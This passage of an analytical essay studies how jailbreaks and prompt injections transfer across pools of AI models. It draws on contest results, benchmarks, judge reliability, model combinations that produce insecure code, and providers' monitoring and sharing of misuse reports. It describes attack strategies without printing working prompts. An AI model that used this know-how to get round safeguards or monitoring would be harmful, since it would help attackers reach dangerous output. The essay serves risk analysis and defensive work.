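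### Rerunning the successful attacks

After the contest, the organisers picked up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each of the resulting 2,679 attacks once on every model, including the one it had originally broken. (Three of the models can't process images, so those skipped the scenarios that needed them.)

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
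|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 0% for Qwen3 VL 235B is rounded, so at most one of its 276 attacks worked on Opus 4.5. At least 95 of the 276 worked on no closed model, and the organisers considered those safe to publish.

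Some asymmetry would appear even if success on one model gave no information about another, because any attack would be more likely to work on a weak model than on a strong one. The stronger evidence of transfer is that attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 did better on other models than the rest of the collection did. On Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, the average attack in the collection worked 30% of the time, compared with at least 44% for those that had broken Opus 4.5.

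Transfer to the strongest model was rare but did happen. Attacks from the whole collection worked on Opus 4.5 about 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. At least half of the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 before worked again, so they account for 22 to 44 of these successes. The other 2,635 attacks, which had already broken another model, succeeded 23 to 45 times, or 0.9% to 1.7% of the time. They were two to three times as likely to work on Opus 4.5 as a contestant's average attempt, but still failed more than 98% of the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that attacks transferred from robust models to weaker ones "but not the other way around". This is slightly too strong, since a few attacks did transfer to Opus 4.5.

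Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. That may be right, but the scenarios could explain part of the difference. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and the other four scenarios belonged to a pilot, so the 44 attacks that succeeded against it came from at most 17 scenarios. Those scenarios are presumably among the easiest to attack on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

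Copying between models also makes transfer look more common. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. If someone used an attack on several weak models before it succeeded on Opus 4.5, it could be among the 44, and it would naturally work on the weak models again. With only 44 attacks, each transfer rate also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks were independent.

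Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken. This is partly because models don't always give the same reply, and partly because the collection contains only attacks that had already succeeded, some of them by luck. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A transfer rate of 44% may therefore be close to an attack's success rate on its original target, and a single failed rerun is weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer.

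### Pool gain when failures are nested

If attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, failures would be perfectly nested and the pool gain would be 1. The transfer results are closer to perfect nesting than to independence, but attacks that succeeded on Opus 4.5 did not always work on the other models, as perfect nesting would require.

The pool gain in the contest is also 1 when counted by scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, so the other twelve models could not add any. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37, so the share of scenarios in which every model failed is at most 35%.

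These counts depend on how many attempts the contestants made. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600, or 530 per scenario. At the average success rate of 8.5% against it, a single attempt per scenario would have broken it in only about three of the 37 scenarios, so other models could have added many more to the total. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, and more might have broken it in more than 13 scenarios.

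The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, very strong attacks broke the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower observed rate after a hundred attempts suggests that some cases are much harder than others, as with repeated requests to a single model.

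The contest's average of 3.2% is one success per 31 attempts, compared with one per 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. This is consistent with the limit set by the weakest model. Contestants chose their own targets, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the averages partly reflect where skilled people spent their time. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

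Newer models also differ widely in how well they resist attack. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces figures in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% against GPT 5.6 Luna.

### Failures that fall in different places

Contestants attacked different models with different inputs, so the contest can't show how often models would fail on the same inputs. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave six models the same 630 cases. Each case combined an ordinary web task with a hidden instruction, and a model failed if it clicked on a planted link or button. Their transfer rates and failure counts are enough to calculate how many cases any two models both failed. The table compares two models with very different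 failure counts to two with closer counts.

| | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that broke the weaker model | 273 | 192 |
| Cases that broke the stronger model | 80 | 171 |
| Cases that broke both | 71 | 115 |
| Cases that broke at least one | 282 | 248 |
| Pool gain | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Pool gain if failures were independent | 1.17 | 1.62 |

DeepSeek-R1 also failed in almost every case where GPT-5 did, so adding GPT-5 to the pool adds only nine cases. Pooling GPT-OSS-120B with Gemini 2.5 Flash adds 56 cases to the 192 that broke Gemini. In both pairs, the two models fail together about twice as often as expected by chance. The second pair has the higher pool gain mainly because its two models are nearly equally hard to break.

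The first pair also shows that unequal failure rates alone can produce asymmetry. The 71 shared cases are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Korgul and colleagues report these as very different transfer rates in the two directions, although both are based on the same 71 cases.

The second model is also much less likely to fail on a case that the first has resisted. GPT-OSS-120B failed on 27% of all cases, but on only 13% of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted. GPT-5's failure rate was 13% overall and 2.5% on the cases that DeepSeek-R1 had resisted.

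For all six models together, the pool gain is between 1.17 and 1.51. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 273 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash adds another 46, so at least 319 cases broke at least one model. The maximum of 412 cases comes from adding the models one at a time and assuming that each contributes every failure it doesn't share with the earlier model it overlaps most. If failures were independent, the six models would have covered about 525 cases, for a pool gain of 1.92. The five extra models therefore added at most about 50% more cases, while requiring six times as many runs in total.

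Other attacks hardly transfer between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that software had optimised against a small Qwen model on seven other models. They worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack designed for those models might still succeed, but an attacker would have to repeat most of the search for each family of models, as a thief must repeat each guess for every salted password.

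### Reusing a discovery

When attacks do transfer, an input that took many trials to find can break several models. Suppose a pool contains 13 equally hard models and each attempt on any of them has a 0.5% chance of success. The first success takes 200 trials on average. If the successful input then works on half of the other twelve models, trying it once on each adds 12 trials and six successes. The attacker has broken seven models in 212 trials, or about 30 per success, instead of the 1,400 that seven separate searches would take. Transfer does not reduce the 200 trials needed for the first success. Elliptic-curve keys show the same pattern, with later breaks taking less work than the first.

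Dziemian argues that breaking the strongest model is the real threat, because an attacker who can do that can probably break all the others. This is a reasonable worry for a company defending many agents. It matters much less to someone who needs one harmful answer from any model, because they can usually break a weaker model long before the strongest.

Attacks can also be reused across tasks. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly the same wording that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one contestant, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Those 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of these scenarios and models, so each attack did not necessarily work in all of them. The five groups they found contain only 117 attacks in total, so most successful attacks did not belong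 to any of them.

Developers can make reusable jailbreaks harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. An attacker can spread that extra work over every request made with the jailbreak, so it adds much less work per request for someone who makes a thousand requests than for someone who wants a single answer.

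An attacker can also skip the search by getting a working jailbreak from its discoverer, so the first success may take only a few queries. This saving comes from the discoverer's earlier work and would be available even with a single target, so it isn't a multi-target speedup. It can shrink as developers release new models. The attacks in Gray Swan's collection worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest.

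### Similar models share jailbreaks

Jailbreaks may transfer partly because models process text in similar ways. A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which it uses to produce a reply. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared these representations in 20 open models from three families. They studied jailbreaks directly, so their evidence doesn't depend on the comparison with hidden instructions.

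To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models score highly if their lists largely agree. The researchers then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, collecting ten replies to each, and asked how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another.

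The prediction was more accurate for more similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. But some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so choosing models with different representations doesn't guarantee that their failures will differ. The relationship was stronger among the larger models (at least 14 billion parameters). Similar models often come from the same developer and may share much of their training data, so this comparison can't show whether similar representations cause the transfer.

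Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks made through a model's text input can work on other models, but attacks that directly alter its internal representations usually don't unless the two models' representations line up closely. Users of a hosted chatbot can normally reach it only through its inputs, so text attacks are more relevant here.

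Similarity between models helps an attacker reuse jailbreaks but reduces the pool gain. A jailbreak found on one model is more likely to work on a similar one, so the attacker needs fewer trials per success. But a similar model is also less likely to answer a request that the first has refused, so adding it to the pool gives the attacker fewer new answers.

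## Judged outputs, unequal models and watched accounts

Every failure rate measured on a language model depends on a person or a program deciding which replies were harmful. In key search, a guess is correct if it reproduces the known ciphertext, except for rare false matches, which a second block exposes. Most harmful answers can't be checked this way. An answer from a weak model may also be of little use, and the company that hosts a model can monitor what people ask it.

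### Choosing a judge

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results in three ways. The first is the keyword judge from their test of repeated requests, which looks only for stock refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is the language model from the same test. Unless a reply is a refusal, it rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. With ratings s and c, the score is

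(s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success.

A jailbreak that translates the request into another language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the keyword judge, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to the third judge. It ranked first of the eight kinds of jailbreak by the keyword judge and last by the third judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

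The third judge isn't always the strictest. Another kind of jailbreak scored 0 out of 150 with the classifier and 56 with the third judge. Nobody has independently checked the third judge's accuracy on these replies. It also rates how convincing an answer is rather than whether it is correct, so detailed, confident instructions that don't work could pass.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They also applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. For Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, and the rates for Llama 2 fell within that range.

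Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. One put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while the other put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher who labelled every reply by hand got 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The first judge missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. The second flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The choice of judge can therefore change which model counts as the weakest in a pool gain calculation.

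All eight judges agreed that 918 of the replies were failures and that ten were successes. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled successful. The judges therefore recognised most failures easily but disagreed about most of the successes, which are what an attacker is looking for.

Some of these disagreements are about which answers should count. For requests about weapons or hacking, the researcher accepted an answer that gave steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer also had to be able to cause harm. Wan and colleagues note that expertise mattered too, since an annotator who can program can judge whether code would run but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

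### False successes in a pool

Adding a model gives a judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake, just as repeating the request does. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge grades 50 replies per request and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one. It would count 39.5% of requests as broken even if no reply was harmful. The result is the same whether the 50 replies come from one model asked 50 times or from five models asked ten times each.

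False successes can also make a pool look more useful than it is. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Suppose a judge makes random errors at those rates while grading three models that all fail on only the same 5% of requests. The true union rate is 5% and the true pool gain is 1. The measured failure rate would be about 6% for each model, the union rate about 11% and the pool gain 1.9. About four-fifths of the apparent gain comes from false alarms that fall on different requests for different models. The rest comes from real successes that the judge missed in one model's reply but caught in another's. If the judge instead made the same mistake on a given request for every model, the pool gain would stay at 1.

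Results for the most resistant models depend most on the judge, because the same error rates make a larger share of reported successes false when harmful answers are rare. For a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, about three in four of the successes such a judge reports would be false, compared with only about 3% for a model that gives one half the time.

The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak largely protects FAR.AI's leaderboard from false successes, because occasional ones can't push a useless jailbreak over it. Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%. For biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, the same jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

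The leaderboard's judge also compares each reply with a list of information a harmful answer should contain. The researchers compiled these lists from answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model they had jailbroken. Their human labellers, who were experts in red teaming rather than in chemistry or biology, checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. They did not establish whether it was accurate.

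Researchers who misjudge a reply get a wrong success rate, but an attacker who does so may stop searching too early or waste work on a useless answer. Suppose one query in 100 gives a usable answer and two give plausible but useless ones. The attacker must then check three answers, on average, for every usable one. If a check takes as much work as 100 queries, each usable answer requires the work of 400 queries, 300 of them for checking. Adding models with the same rates to the pool reduces neither the querying nor the checking. In key search, checking a candidate key takes one more encryption.

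### The quality of a jailbroken answer

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals and still spoil its answer. Measuring this requires questions with known answers, which harmful requests seldom have. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved the problem by making models refuse mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy lost,

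(A − J) / A,

where A is the model's accuracy without the added refusals and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 80% right and a jailbroken version gets 60% right, the tax is 25%.

The researchers tested eight jailbreaks, and some that were about equally good at getting past refusals had very different effects on accuracy. A few had almost no effect, but the worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%. An attack success rate based only on refusals would not show this difference.

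Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result, so these figures show the losses a skilled attacker would face. They recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less useful.

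The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required a version of Opus 4.6 to take actions, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five sets of questions are too few to establish that reasoning is the cause. Still, the loss on long practical tasks may exceed the headline figure.

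A less capable model therefore knows less to begin with and loses more of what it knows. Which model in a pool is weakest then depends on whether we count all answers or only usable ones. Suppose that Model A answers half of an attacker's queries but only a tenth of its answers are good enough to use, while Model B answers 5% of queries and nine-tenths of its answers are good enough. A is ten times easier to break if we count all answers, but the two are almost equal if we count only usable ones, at 5% and 4.5% of queries.

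The effect depends on the request. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text may be harmful in itself, whereas help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and practical. Nearly any model can write an abusive letter, so the whole pool counts for that request. For a difficult technical request, only a few models in the pool may give useful answers. The easiest model to break is not always a poor one. Of the four models that FAR.AI compared, the one that was easiest to break was its company's flagship.

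### Open models without safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from these open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove them, and that the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that users can disable the standard defences of refusal, monitoring and intervention. It also cites an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer.

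If a model no longer refuses, getting a first answer takes about one query. The quality of that answer depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

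This is one company's test of one area, and a good score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through real laboratory work. If the gap is generally that small, though, many attackers don't need to search a pool of hosted models. The search matters mainly for requests that the best open model can't answer well, and probably only a few hosted models can answer those.

### Using models together

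The analysis so far assumes that each model in the pool must produce the whole answer by itself. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that this assumption can badly understate the risk. The paper measured how often models produced working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 tasks and GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus alone never did, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

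By the union bound, two models that each attempted the whole task would have succeeded at most about 3% of the time between them. The pair's pool gain was about 13, above the limit of 2 for two separate models, because the bound doesn't apply when both models contribute to a single output. Key search has no equivalent, since wrong keys can't be combined into a right one.

The size of the effect varied widely. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while a smaller Llama model reached only 4% with the same partner. A stronger partner usually made the combination more effective. All of these models are now old, and a human expert might have judged the code differently from GPT-4. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one from 3% to 43%. That jump supports the researchers' view that developers should test models in combination as well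 as alone.

### What each provider can see

Unlike guesses in a private key search, queries to a hosted model usually cost money, and the provider can keep a record of them. (The attacker doesn't always pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one who used an AI access key stolen from another organisation for about three weeks.)

A provider can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned only from this second request that the campaign had apparently gone ahead.

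OpenAI then searched the internet and found posts with a hashtag named in the progress report, but they had attracted hardly any attention. Other reports from the user mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used them. It also did not establish whether another model had helped with the plan that ChatGPT refused to write. The case shows that a refusal may not stop a determined group, but it is weaker evidence that the group found a model less likely to refuse.

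OpenAI has reported several other groups that seemed to use more than one company's models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to research how DeepSeek might automate the work. OpenAI could see the research but not whether the users went on to automate the work, or with which model. Many of the requests it examined were also ambiguous, because a request to translate a text or modify code may be innocent or part of an attack, and the provider often sees only that request. Providers also usually can't tell why someone chose their model. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that operations from China used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy, and that OpenAI could not determine why they had preferred an American model to a Chinese one.

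A provider sees much more when a model carries out the work itself. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that ran much of its hacking through Claude. From the group's activity, investigators identified more than 20 organisations it had targeted, the tools it used and some of the data it stole. Even then, they could not confirm everything. For example, they report only as a claim that one criminal group could control electric-car chargers in people's homes.

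Anthropic investigated misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Except in one case of illicit copying, the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards on the more powerful models greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards may explain the pattern, but attackers may also have found the other models good enough, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

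The developer of an open-weight model sees none of this when someone runs a private copy.

### Warnings between companies

Each company can close an attacker's account on its own service, much as a login limit counts failures on one account. Warning other companies would make a ban more effective. Suppose, as an invented example, that each query has a 1% chance of producing what the attacker wants and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before a ban. With five equally hard providers that don't warn each other, the chance of succeeding on at least one is about 60%. If a ban by one provider took effect at all five, the chance would fall back to 17%.

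In this example, the pool makes success more likely only because the attacker can continue elsewhere after a ban, and no query becomes more effective. Key search has no equivalent advantage, because the key's owner can't interrupt the search.

Companies do sometimes connect cases. OpenAI learned from Anthropic's published report that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It made this connection long after it had acted against the actor. Both companies say they pass information to industry partners, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists them among the sources that alert Anthropic to misuse.

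Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023, have a more formal arrangement. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, they signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, and that the agreement also covers information about potential attackers. The update doesn't say how many warnings they have exchanged or how quickly.

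Sharing a jailbreak lets other developers fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it on their models, so it helps most against attacks that transfer and little against weaknesses specific to one model. Sharing information about an attacker could help in both cases, if the receiving company can recognise the same person among its own users.

The agreement is voluntary and covers only part of the pool. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to the US Congress (Meserole, 2026). They do not include the developer of the weakest model on FAR.AI's leaderboard or the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

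Other forms of cooperation have different aims. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company to share information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts from China to steal their technology. That protects the companies' property but may do nothing about a person seeking a harmful answer. In an issue brief, the Forum (2026) separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a single mechanism for all three could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.
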